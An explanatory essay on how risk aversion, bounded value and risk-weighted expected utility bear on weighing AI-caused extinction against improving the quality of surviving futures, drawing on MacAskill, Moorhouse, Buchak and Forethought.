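# Risk aversion and the weighing of AI's catastrophic and utopian outcomes

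## What does it mean to weight AI's bad outcomes more heavily than its good ones?

Advanced AI systems that escape human control might kill everyone, or fill the future with things of no worth. Advanced AI might also end most disease and poverty and let civilisation flourish for an extremely long time. There is a wide range of futures between these, in which people survive and life is tolerable but nowhere near as good as it could have been. Anyone with money or years of work to give has to choose between making the worst futures less likely and making the best ones more likely. That choice depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how one ought to weigh a bad outcome against a good one.

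The standard way to choose between uncertain options is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), ranking options by expected value is the prevailing theory of rational choice, though risk aversion is one of four major challenges to it. In an example from Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity*, one bird reserve offers ten species for sure, and another offers a 60% chance of twenty and a 40% chance of none, an average of twelve. A risk-neutral person, who looks only at expected value, picks the second. Many people would pick the first, and they don't seem unreasonable. They are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a narrow spread of outcomes to a wide one with the same average,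 and will sometimes accept a lower average to get it.

Many people compare the world's problems in a way that assumes risk neutrality. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours scores problems on scale (how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem), neglectedness (how few resources already go to it) and tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve). Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The framework acknowledges in brackets that risk aversion can make the two unequal in value, but calls the equivalence a good approximation. That may be fair for malaria, but it is much less obviously fair for a problem whose possible outcomes run from extinction to something like utopia.

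### Surviving and Flourishing

*Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), gives the clearest risk-neutral comparison of the two kinds of work. He divides the prospects for the future into Surviving (S), the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing (F), the expected value of the future if it does.

An existential catastrophe, in this sense, is an event that fixes the value of the future near zero. Extinction is the clearest example. Takeover by an AI with worthless goals also counts, even if the AI keeps some humans alive, much as humans have kept giant pandas. Value is measured on a scale where extinction scores 0 and a "best feasible future" scores 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, so a few futures might score above 1. Futures worse than extinction score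 below 0, and they lower F rather than S.

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion piece from the research organisation that published MacAskill's essays, derives the model in a few steps. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival times the value of the future given survival, plus the chance of catastrophe times the value of the future given catastrophe. The last of these values is close to zero by definition (within 0.1 percentage points), so the second part drops out. Forethought also assumes that nobody today can change the odds of survival in later centuries, which makes those odds a constant that affects every option equally. What remains is:

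Expected value ≈ S × F

MacAskill's illustration sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.08. Eliminating the risk of existential catastrophe entirely would raise S to 1 and the value of the future to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Ensuring that every surviving future was a best feasible one would instead raise F to 1 and the value of the future to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating all the risk.

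The ratio depends on how the improvements are measured. Raising F by one percentage point does only 8 times as much good as raising S by one point. The figure of 36 comes from closing the same *proportion* of each variable's gap to 1, and F's gap is much larger. In general, the proportional ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is very sensitive to the inputs. It is 1.9 when S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, but 9,801 when S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. Forethought settles on a ratio on the order of 100.

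Another risk-neutral reason to value work on survival less is that a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought gives the example of two equally likely states of the world, in which a well-run world has F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one has F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But anyone who averts a catastrophe should be 95% confident that they are in the badly run world, because catastrophe was much more likely there. The future they have saved therefore has an expected value of 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average.

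The 36-fold figure compares only scale, so it doesn't show that work on Flourishing is the better use of a year. Forethought guesses that such work is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel, and MacAskill claims only that the priorities are roughly comparable. The figure also assumes risk neutrality, giving the loss of everything no weight beyond its expected value. Someone could accept both of MacAskill's estimates and still reject his comparison by denying that equal expected gains are equally worth having.

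### An example with three outcomes

Comparing two projects that a risk-neutral person would rate as equal helps isolate that disagreement. The numbers in the example below are invented and are not forecasts.

| Outcome | Value | Probability now | With the survival project | With the quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Ordinary future | 0.1 | 75% | 84% | 74% |
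| Great future | 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Expected value | | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The survival project moves nine percentage points of probability from extinction to the ordinary future, which is worth 0.1 more. The quality project moves one percentage point from the ordinary future to the great one, which is worth 0.9 more. Each project therefore raises expected value by 0.009.

The survival project gives a higher chance of at least an ordinary future (89% against 80%), but the quality project gives a higher chance of a great one (6% against 5%). The choice between them can therefore depend on one's attitude to risk.

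MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. An ordinary future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that under this definition, their view of how good the future could be has uncomfortable results. It implies that one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that sound wonderful.

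A reader who dislikes such gambles can object in two ways. They can argue that 0.1 is too low, because an ordinary future with billions of decent lives has far more than a tenth of the value of a great one. Or they can accept that the great future contains ten times as much good, but deny that this settles which gamble to take.

### Four reasons to prefer the survival project

The first objection leads to the view that value has a limit. If there is a maximum to how good a future can be, however many happy people it contains, an ordinary future may already achieve a good part of it. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 0.5 instead of 0.1. Moving from extinction to an ordinary future and moving from an ordinary future to a great one are then each worth 0.5, so the survival project gains 0.045 and the quality project 0.005. Expected value still ranks the options, and nobody needs to be risk-averse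 about value itself.

The second objection leads to a risk-averse decision rule, which keeps the values at 0, 0.1 and 1 but changes how they combine. According to Cardiff University, rules of this kind give worse outcomes more weight than expected utility theory does, and better outcomes less. The best-developed version is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. In the example, a gain of 0.009 from escaping extinction would count for more than a gain of 0.009 from reaching greatness.

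One choice between the projects isn't enough to tell whether someone believes value is limited or is averse to risk in value itself. The two views differ in which assumptions about rational preference they can keep. The mathematicians John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of *some* scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, the axioms require that a person can compare any two gambles, that the rankings do not run in circles, that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order (independence). Someone who believes value is limited can accept all four and dispute only the scale. Someone who is averse to risk in value itself has to violate an axiom, usually independence, and also needs a measure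 of value that does not assume people maximise its expectation.

A person can easily count one intuition twice here. They might assign a lower value to the great future because betting on it feels reckless, and then apply a risk-averse rule to that lowered value. If the bet felt reckless because of its risk, the rule already accounts for that feeling.

Another reason for caution is that bad things may matter more than good ones, so that preventing suffering is more important than creating the same amount of happiness. In the example, extinction scores 0 because it is an absence of value, and no outcome scores lower. The asymmetry therefore strengthens the case for the survival project only if the dying itself counts as a great evil, in addition to the loss of the future. If the table includes futures worse than extinction, giving extra weight to bad things can count against survival.

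Finally, some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. They want to reject the argument that a minuscule chance of an astronomically good future outweighs any sure benefit. A 5% chance is not minuscule, so rounding down doesn't change the example either. It would matter if the great future had a one-in-a-billion chance and a value large enough to compensate. Rounding down could also weaken the case for working to prevent extinction, since the chance that one person's work makes the difference between survival and extinction may be small enough to count as zero.

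### Why two outcomes are not enough

The question of how to weigh AI's good and bad outcomes would hardly arise if there were only two possible outcomes, doom and utopia, as people often discuss AI as though there were. If every future were either great or worthless, the only useful thing a project could do would be to make a great future more likely. Timid and reckless people would both want to raise that probability as much as possible. Capping the value of outcomes would not change this, as long as great futures were still worth more than worthless ones.

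The formal condition behind this is called stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. With two outcomes, the option with the better chance of the great future always dominates, and any sensible attitude to risk respects dominance. The crudest form of pessimism, which judges an option only by its worst possible result, violates dominance because it treats a 1% and a 99% chance of the great future as equally good whenever disaster is possible. But even extreme pessimists can avoid this mistake. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has shown how to extend Buchak's rule to include a preference for the best worst case, or for the best best case, and still satisfy stochastic dominance.

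The two-outcome picture underlies an influential rule of thumb from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the three-outcome example, a follower of Maxipok would back the survival project, even if the quality project doubled the chance of a great future to 10% and so raised expected value to 0.17, against the survival project's 0.134. The rule depends on a factual claim about which futures are likely. It doesn't require the extreme risk aversion this choice suggests, and Bostrom's original argument for putting existential risk first was addressed to risk-neutral utilitarians. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

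Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this claim Dichotomy and argues against it. The paper divides the gain from any action into "existential impact" and "trajectory impact". Existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value a surviving future would have had without the action. Trajectory impact is the change in the value of surviving futures, multiplied by the chance of survival after the action. Maxipok counts only existential impact. On the invented numbers above, the quality project has no existential impact and a trajectory impact of 0.009. The survival project has an existential impact of about 0.014 and a trajectory impact of about −0.005, because the futures it rescues are all ordinary and lower the average value of surviving futures.

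Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, can lead to plain mistakes. In one of Forethought's cases, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Maxipok favours the world government, even though humanity would keep 95% of the future's expected value with it and 99% without it.

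Dichotomy can also hold in two ways, which matters for AI because they favour opposite projects. If value has a low ceiling, or if any decent civilisation eventually converges on a near-best state, then ordinary futures belong with the great ones and the survival project is clearly better. If instead the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than typical ones, ordinary futures belong with extinction, so mere survival is worth almost nothing and the quality project is far better. Forethought rejects the convergence argument because a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, and is agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest.

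The most persuasive objection to Dichotomy is that groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, and some will use their share far better than others. If the groups that use their share best get a tenth of the resources, the rest produce little of value or disvalue, and value grows in proportion to resources, then the future is worth about 0.1, which is neither great nor worthless.

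## Does a limit on how good the future can be favour preventing catastrophe?

The figure of 0.1 for a future in which the best groups hold a tenth of the resources depends on value growing in proportion to resources, which many people would doubt. A galaxy full of happy people may be better than one happy planet, but it is much less clear that it is billions of times better. If each additional good thing adds less value than the one before, a tenth of the resources could secure far more than a tenth of the value, and so could an ordinary future that never leaves the solar system.

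### How diminishing returns lead to risk aversion

Money is the usual illustration. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes someone who would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150. Both options average $100, so the expected payment can't explain the preference. Expected utility theory explains it by supposing that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Suppose the person's utility is the square root of the sum they receive. Then $100 gives them 10 units, $50 gives 7.1 and $150 gives 12.2, so the gamble averages only 9.7.

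Mathematicians call a curve of this shape, on which each extra unit adds less than the last, concave. Anyone who maximises the expectation of a concave function of money is risk-averse about money, though still risk-neutral about utility. The same goes for good lives, or whatever else makes a future good. A concave function may rise for ever, as the square root does, or level off below a ceiling, in which case it is bounded above. A simple bounded function will do for the illustrations in this section:

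f(x) = x / (1 + x)

It gives 0.5 for one unit of good, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten, and it never reaches 1.

For whole futures, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, put their gamble-based definition of value into a formula:

v(F) = p, when F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction

If the rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, the resulting scale is cardinal, meaning that it measures the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

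The numbers therefore already include any diminishing returns. Someone who would give up an ordinary future only for at least an 80% chance of the best one values the ordinary future at 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that judging a gamble to be better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, because it might be wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

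In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered a hypothetical bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to effective altruism. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*).

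Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he accepted the bet on the condition that the two Earths were in universes that don't interact. Otherwise people might have settled the second planet eventually anyway, and the copy wouldn't really double the value.

Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. The chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 0.12%, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. Cowen objected that a player who keeps going is nearly certain to destroy everything. He compared the bet to the St. Petersburg paradox, a game whose prizes keep doubling, so that its expected payout is infinite and an expected-value maximiser should pay any price to play. Bankman-Fried answered that continued play might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

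His risk neutrality began from a reasonable observation about charity. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin quotes him agreeing with the interviewer Rob Wiblin that it would be madness to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion for one's own benefit, since there is only so much a person can buy. Wiblin said the gamble is not so crazy for an altruist, because the returns to doing good hardly decline at the scale of one person's money. That may well be true when one fortune is at stake and the rest of the world's wealth is unaffected, but the bet on the Earth applies the same reasoning to everything of value at once.

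Most people recoil from the bet. After Judge Kaplan, who presided over Bankman-Fried's fraud case, described him as willing to flip a coin for life on Earth, Cowen (2024) recalled the conversation in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Diminishing returns would explain the recoil. A player should accept a round only if doubling the number of Earths multiplies value by more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96. With the function f, going from one Earth to two multiplies value by only 1.33, so the player should refuse.

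The square root gives the same verdict, even though it has no ceiling, because doubling the number of Earths multiplies its value by only 1.41. But suppose that Cowen had offered four Earths for one. The square root of four is two, so each round is again worth 1.02 times the last, and the player is back on the road to ruin. Any unbounded function is open to some version of this bet with bigger prizes. A ceiling puts a stop to it. Once a world has more than 51% of the greatest possible value, no prize can compensate for a 49% chance of losing it all. So the original bet is good evidence for diminishing returns, but it supports a limit only for people who would also refuse however large the prize became. (Unbounded value has formal problems too, which come from tiny chances of enormous gains.)

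### The two projects at different values

If the ordinary future in the running example has value v, the survival project's nine percentage points of probability are worth 0.09v, and the quality project's single point is worth 0.01(1 − v). The ratio of the first to the second is 9v / (1 − v).

| Value of the ordinary future | Gain from the survival project | Gain from the quality project | Comparison |
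|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 0.009999 | Quality gains about 1,100 times as much |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.005 | Survival gains 9 times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.002 | Survival gains 36 times as much |

The 36 in the last row has no connection with MacAskill's 36-fold figure, which happens to point the other way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.8 and 0.0001 to illustrate how people who think value has a limit, and people who don't, might respectively rate what they call common-sense utopia. In this future, which is confined to the solar system, a hundred billion people at any one time live wonderfully happy and free lives, nature has recovered, war has ended and animals hardly suffer. Offered this for certain or a 10% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, nearly everyone's intuition is to take the common-sense utopia. A value of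 0.8 fits that intuition, but 0.0001 does not. Even 0.0001 is far higher than the rating would be if value simply grew with the number of well-used stars. They estimate that about 10²² stars are within humanity's reach, so a utopia around one of them would then be worth about 10⁻²².

*No Easy Eutopia* argues that most limits on value don't get us from the top row of the table to the bottom one. The paper calls a way of valuing futures "easygoing" if a wide range of futures comes close to the best, and "fussy" if only a narrow range does. More exactly, a view is fussy if "mostly-great" futures, those worth more than 0.5, are very unlikely (under 1%, say) unless someone deliberately aims for what is best.

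A view on which value grows in proportion to the amount of good, without limit, is plainly fussy. Some 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even using every galaxy wouldn't be enough to achieve most of that value if the best uses of matter and energy are far better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they are, partly because people report large differences between their own best experiences. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports are weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet, but the number of galaxies is enough to show that the view is fussy.

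### A limit on the value of the whole universe

The most natural limit applies to the universe as a whole, so that its value is a concave function of all the good in it, here and elsewhere, and can't exceed some maximum.

But the universe very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, since on leading cosmological theories the observable part is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. Whatever humanity does then adds very little to a very large total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds.

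Suppose the ordinary future contains one unit of good and the great future contains ten. If nothing of value exists elsewhere, the function f gives the ordinary future a value of 0.5 and the great one 0.91. The ordinary future is then worth 55% as much as the great one, and the survival project gains 11 times as much as the quality project. Now suppose other civilisations already account for a million units. The ordinary future raises the total to 1,000,001 and the great future raises it to 1,000,010, so under f the great future adds 9.9999 times as much value as the ordinary one. The ordinary future is again worth about 10% as much as the great one, and the two projects are almost equally valuable.

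So a universe-wide limit leaves humanity's choices almost risk-neutral, however low the maximum is. But this conclusion depends on there being valuable life elsewhere. If there were none, humanity would account for all the value in the universe, and the curve would matter a great deal. It seems odd for the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future to depend on whether there are aliens too distant for any telescope to detect, and some people will take that as a reason to look for another kind of limit.

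### A limit on the difference humanity makes

The alternative is to apply the curve only to what humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. What happens inside the bubble counts in full, however many other bubbles there are. The maximum also has to be low, because if even a civilisation of 10²² stars fell far short of it, the curve would again be almost straight.

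This kind of limit conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. An example from Greaves and colleagues, with its numbers divided by ten, shows the conflict. A fair coin flip determines how much good exists regardless of which option is chosen, and the table gives the total good in the world.

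| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 + x |

For any positive amount x, both A and B guarantee a total of at least 1 and give an even chance of at least 2, but only B can exceed 2. So B dominates A, which makes it the better option for someone who cares only about how good the world is.

Compared with doing nothing, A adds 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while B adds nothing on heads and 2 + x on tails. Someone who applies f to the difference each option makes scores A at 0.5 for certain and B at half of f(2 + x), which is always below 0.5 because f never reaches 1. With a limit this low, they wrongly choose A however large x is. Other risk-averse attitudes to one's own difference lead to that mistake only when x is small enough.

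Greaves and colleagues claim only that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, and they leave open whether other moral considerations might support them. Someone who cares about the future of Earth's descendants in particular, much as parents care about their own children, doesn't violate dominance with respect to that future. But they can no longer present the limit as an impartial judgement of how good the universe is. Dropping dominance is also a bigger concession than it may seem. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that, given enough background uncertainty about how good one's options are, stochastic dominance alone yields most of the plausible results of expected-value reasoning and avoids most of its paradoxes. People who dislike maximising expected value therefore have particular reason to keep dominance.

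### Adding up goods and bads

Suppose one accepts that cost. Real futures contain suffering as well as happiness, and a low limit works very differently depending on when the bads enter the sum. Let g be the amount of good in humanity's future and b the amount of bad, in units that cancel one for one at small scales. Extend f to negative amounts by symmetry, so that one unit of bad scores −0.5. There are then two ways to combine them:

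Separate aggregation: v = f(g) + f(−b)

Joint aggregation: v = f(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, with ten units of good and one unit of bad, to a pure future, with five units of good and no bad. On separate aggregation, the pure future is better, scoring 0.83 against 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 for the mixed one. On joint aggregation, the mixed future is better, scoring f(10 − 1) = 0.9 against 0.83. The ranking changes because separate aggregation applies diminishing returns to the goods while the first bads still count at nearly full strength.

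At the scale of the stars, even a tiny share of bad things can cancel half the value of the good. Suppose goods and bads are treated symmetrically, with limits of 1 and −1, and a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, its goods are worth almost exactly 1. Its bads amount to one star's worth, so they are worth −0.5. The total is about 0.5, and any more bad would take the future below the mostly-great threshold. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion is four millionths of a cent.

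If someone adds up goods and bads separately and sets a low upper limit on the value of the goods, a future can therefore easily contain enough good for them, but it must also contain virtually nothing bad. If bads weigh more than goods, or have no lower limit, even smaller amounts of bad are enough to make a future fall short. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a lower limit implausible, since it could justify adding vast suffering to a terrible world for the sake of a little happiness.

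The result depends on what counts as one bad thing, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't settle. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary of the essay by MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username), a reader posting as OscarD asks whether to add up moments, whole lives or galaxies. The choice could decide whether separate aggregation is impossibly demanding or merely strict. If every painful moment counts as a bad, any inhabited galaxy would inevitably contain a great many. If each person's joys and pains cancel first and only lives that are bad overall count, a large civilisation might have hardly any.

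Joint aggregation does make good futures easy to reach, because plenty of good can make up for a fair amount of bad. But it also has an odd consequence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". If a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them, the net amount is zero and the future is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the net amount to one unit and the score to 0.5. That is halfway from extinction to the best possible future, even though the change is too small for anyone in those galaxies to notice.

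OscarD proposed avoiding this by multiplying the average welfare of everyone who lives by a concave function of how many there are. One more happy solar system barely changes either number, so it doesn't reverse the overall judgement. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed much the same view, and that it keeps several problems of joint aggregation. He said that it must still apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes proportional in practice, that it makes the value of one region depend on what exists in unrelated regions, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good in expectation. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said he leaned towards value without a limit.

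The last problem on MacAskill's list affects any view that sets a low limit on how good the future can be but no limit on how bad it can be. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, the best feasible future scores 1 on such a view and the worst scores −10,000. A one in 10,000 chance of the worst future is then enough to cancel out a near-certainty of the best, so someone who adopted the limit to protect ordinary survival could end up with a view that counts against it.

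Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible subset of the possible views. A fair reply is that the proportional view is also deeply counterintuitive, since it ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If every view conflicts with some strong intuition, one such conflict isn't enough to refute a view. But their argument does show that a limit on value puts ordinary futures near the top only if the limit is low, it applies only to the difference humanity makes, and goods cancel bads before the curve is applied.

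### Can great futures be easy to reach without a low limit?

Some of the optimism about futures in which civilisation survives depends on the hope that it will go on to do nearly everything right, and not on any limit to how good the future can be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are wary of this because many things have to go right. A rich and free society could still treat digital minds badly, misjudge what makes a life go well, or let whoever gets there first take the resources of space. They model value as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a low score on any one factor makes the total value low. With five factors, each averages 0.5 but the product averages only 1/32, or about 0.03.

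The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the same summary, thinks this model undermines the case for working to improve the future's quality. If value is that fragile, a project that fixes one factor leaves many others wrong, and moves the future from perhaps 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹. He thinks most of the expected value lies in worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically, so the best thing to do is to prevent a catastrophe, such as extinction or a whimsical permanent dictator, from derailing such a world.

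MacAskill accepted much of this. He said Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but with five there could be worlds where people have got all but one right and fixing the last makes a large difference. Moorhouse added that expected value is higher when the factors rise and fall together, even if none of them improves on average. In the five-factor model, linking them all in this way raises the average product from 0.03 to about 0.17. MacAskill resisted only the extension of Shulman's point to worlds where success is easy because value has a low limit. It is not obvious that reaching the top of a capped scale matters as much as reaching the top of an uncapped one.

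The philosopher Richard Chappell, writing about extinction risk on the same forum, also finds it reasonably credible that humanity could reliably secure astronomically valuable futures if it avoids extinction this century. *No Easy Eutopia* itself allows that people may hit a narrow target by aiming at it.

This kind of optimism has a large effect on the running example. If the ordinary future is still worth 0.1, but the nine points of probability that the survival project moves away from extinction go to the great future, the survival project gains 0.09, ten times as much as the quality project. Someone who is confident enough that survivors will build a great future can therefore put survival first without assuming a limit on value or being averse to risk.

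### What each limit does to the stakes of AI

If there is no limit on how good the future can be, or if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, MacAskill's comparison holds, and perfecting the surviving futures gains 36 times as much value as removing the risk of existential catastrophe. If AI causes most of that risk and could also bring about most of the improvement, its upside accounts for far more of what is at stake than its downside does.

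With joint aggregation and a low limit on the difference humanity makes, Flourishing rises from 0.1 to 0.8 if surviving futures are typically about as good as common-sense utopia. With the chance of survival still at 80%, removing the risk of catastrophe and perfecting the surviving futures each gain 0.16, so perfecting them no longer has a 36-fold advantage. But without a lower limit, a small probability that AI leads to a future worse than extinction can outweigh both gains.

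On separate aggregation, AI's downside includes flaws that hardly anyone would call a catastrophe. For a civilisation across 10²² stars, the function f gives a value of about 1/(1 + b), where b is the number of stars' worth of bad things. Nine stars' worth lowers this to 0.1, where the survival and quality projects tie. If AI lets people settle the galaxies and they mistreat even a minute fraction of the digital minds they create there, the result could be worth little more than extinction. Preventing AI takeover would be valuable mainly if the survivors eliminated nearly all suffering.

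All these figures are shares of the best feasible future, and a low limit makes that future less valuable. If value is proportional to resources, the loss from human extinction is up to 10²² times the value of a common-sense utopia. If value follows f, the loss is at most twice the value of that utopia. A low limit therefore makes AI catastrophe more important relative to AI's upside, but it makes both less important relative to malaria or poverty today, where the stakes were never astronomical.

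## How does a risk-averse decision rule compare survival with a better future?

Someone who rejects every limit on value can still prefer the survival project if they use a risk-averse rule such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which gives less weight to improvements that only good luck would bring.

### Counting improvements from the bottom up

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains REU using the example of a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 4.

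One can reach the same 4 by starting from the worst outcome and adding improvements. The visitor gets at least 2 whatever happens, 1 more if the weather is warm or hot (an 80% chance), and another 3 if it is hot (a 40% chance):

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4

REU keeps these steps but replaces each probability p with r(p), where r is a "risk function" that reflects how much a person cares about benefits that arrive only in the best p of cases. If r(p) = p², the 80% chance counts as 64% and the 40% chance as 16%, so the trip is worth less:

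2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12

For any list of outcomes ordered from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, … uₙ, the formula is:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, REU is the same as expected utility. If r is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, then the less likely a benefit is, the less weight it gets relative to its probability. Buchak calls a person with a convex r risk-avoidant.

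The function p² represents fairly severe risk aversion. Someone who uses it values a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Why this differs from diminishing returns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, but for different reasons. One can't tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worth nothing to her. The other enjoys each cup equally but cares a lot about being sure of at least one. On expected utility, the flip is worth half a cup to the first drinker. It is worth the same to the second if his risk function is p² (0.25 × 2).

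Other choices would distinguish them. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about people who maximise expected utility. If such a person would refuse an even gamble between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they were, they must also be so absurdly cautious as to refuse an even gamble between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. A risk-avoidant person who values every dollar equally and uses p² also refuses the small gamble, but accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

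Buchak therefore treats attitude to risk as a third component of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. A person can have diminishing returns, a convex risk function, both or neither.

### The running example with r(p) = p²

The running example has only two improvements. Going from extinction to an ordinary future is worth 0.1, and going from an ordinary future to a great one is worth 0.9.

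| | Chance of at least an ordinary future | Its weight, r(p) | Chance of a great future | Its weight, r(p) | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.06625 |
| With the survival project | 0.89 | 0.7921 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.08146 |
| With the quality project | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.06724 |

Under the risk-averse rule, the survival project gains 0.0152 and the quality project gains 0.00099, a ratio of about 15 to 1, although a risk-neutral person rates the two projects as equal.

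The survival project wins because r is steeper at high probabilities. When a project slightly raises the probability of an improvement, the gain in REU is the gain in expected value multiplied by the slope of r at that probability. The slope of p² is 2p, which is 1.6 at 0.80 and 0.1 at 0.05. If the two projects offer equal expected gains, the survival project therefore raises REU about 16 times as much, whatever the value of the ordinary future. The exact ratio is a little lower because the projects' effects on the probabilities are not tiny.

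A great future also counts as at least an ordinary one, so it can never be the more likely of the two. A convex r is steeper at the higher probability, so the survival project ranks higher whatever the exact numbers are. This assumes that no future is worse than extinction. If some are, saving humanity also makes those futures more likely, and the ranking can reverse.

The result also holds without REU. The survival project's probabilities become the quality project's if ten percentage points move out of the ordinary future, nine to extinction and one to the great future. This shift leaves the average value unchanged, so the quality project is the same gamble with its outcomes more spread out. Anyone who dislikes such spreads in value will choose the survival project, whichever rule they follow. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) reports a proof by Chew, Karni and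 Safra that people who weight improvements by rank, as REU does, dislike every such spread if and only if their r is convex and their utility has no increasing returns.

### How the rule combines with diminishing returns

The effects of diminishing returns and risk avoidance multiply. If the ordinary future is worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, the survival project gains 9 times as much as the quality project in expected value and about 138 times as much under REU with p². The rule can also favor survival even when the ordinary future is worth little. A risk-neutral person prefers the quality project whenever the ordinary future is worth less than 0.1, but someone who uses p² prefers it only below about 0.007.

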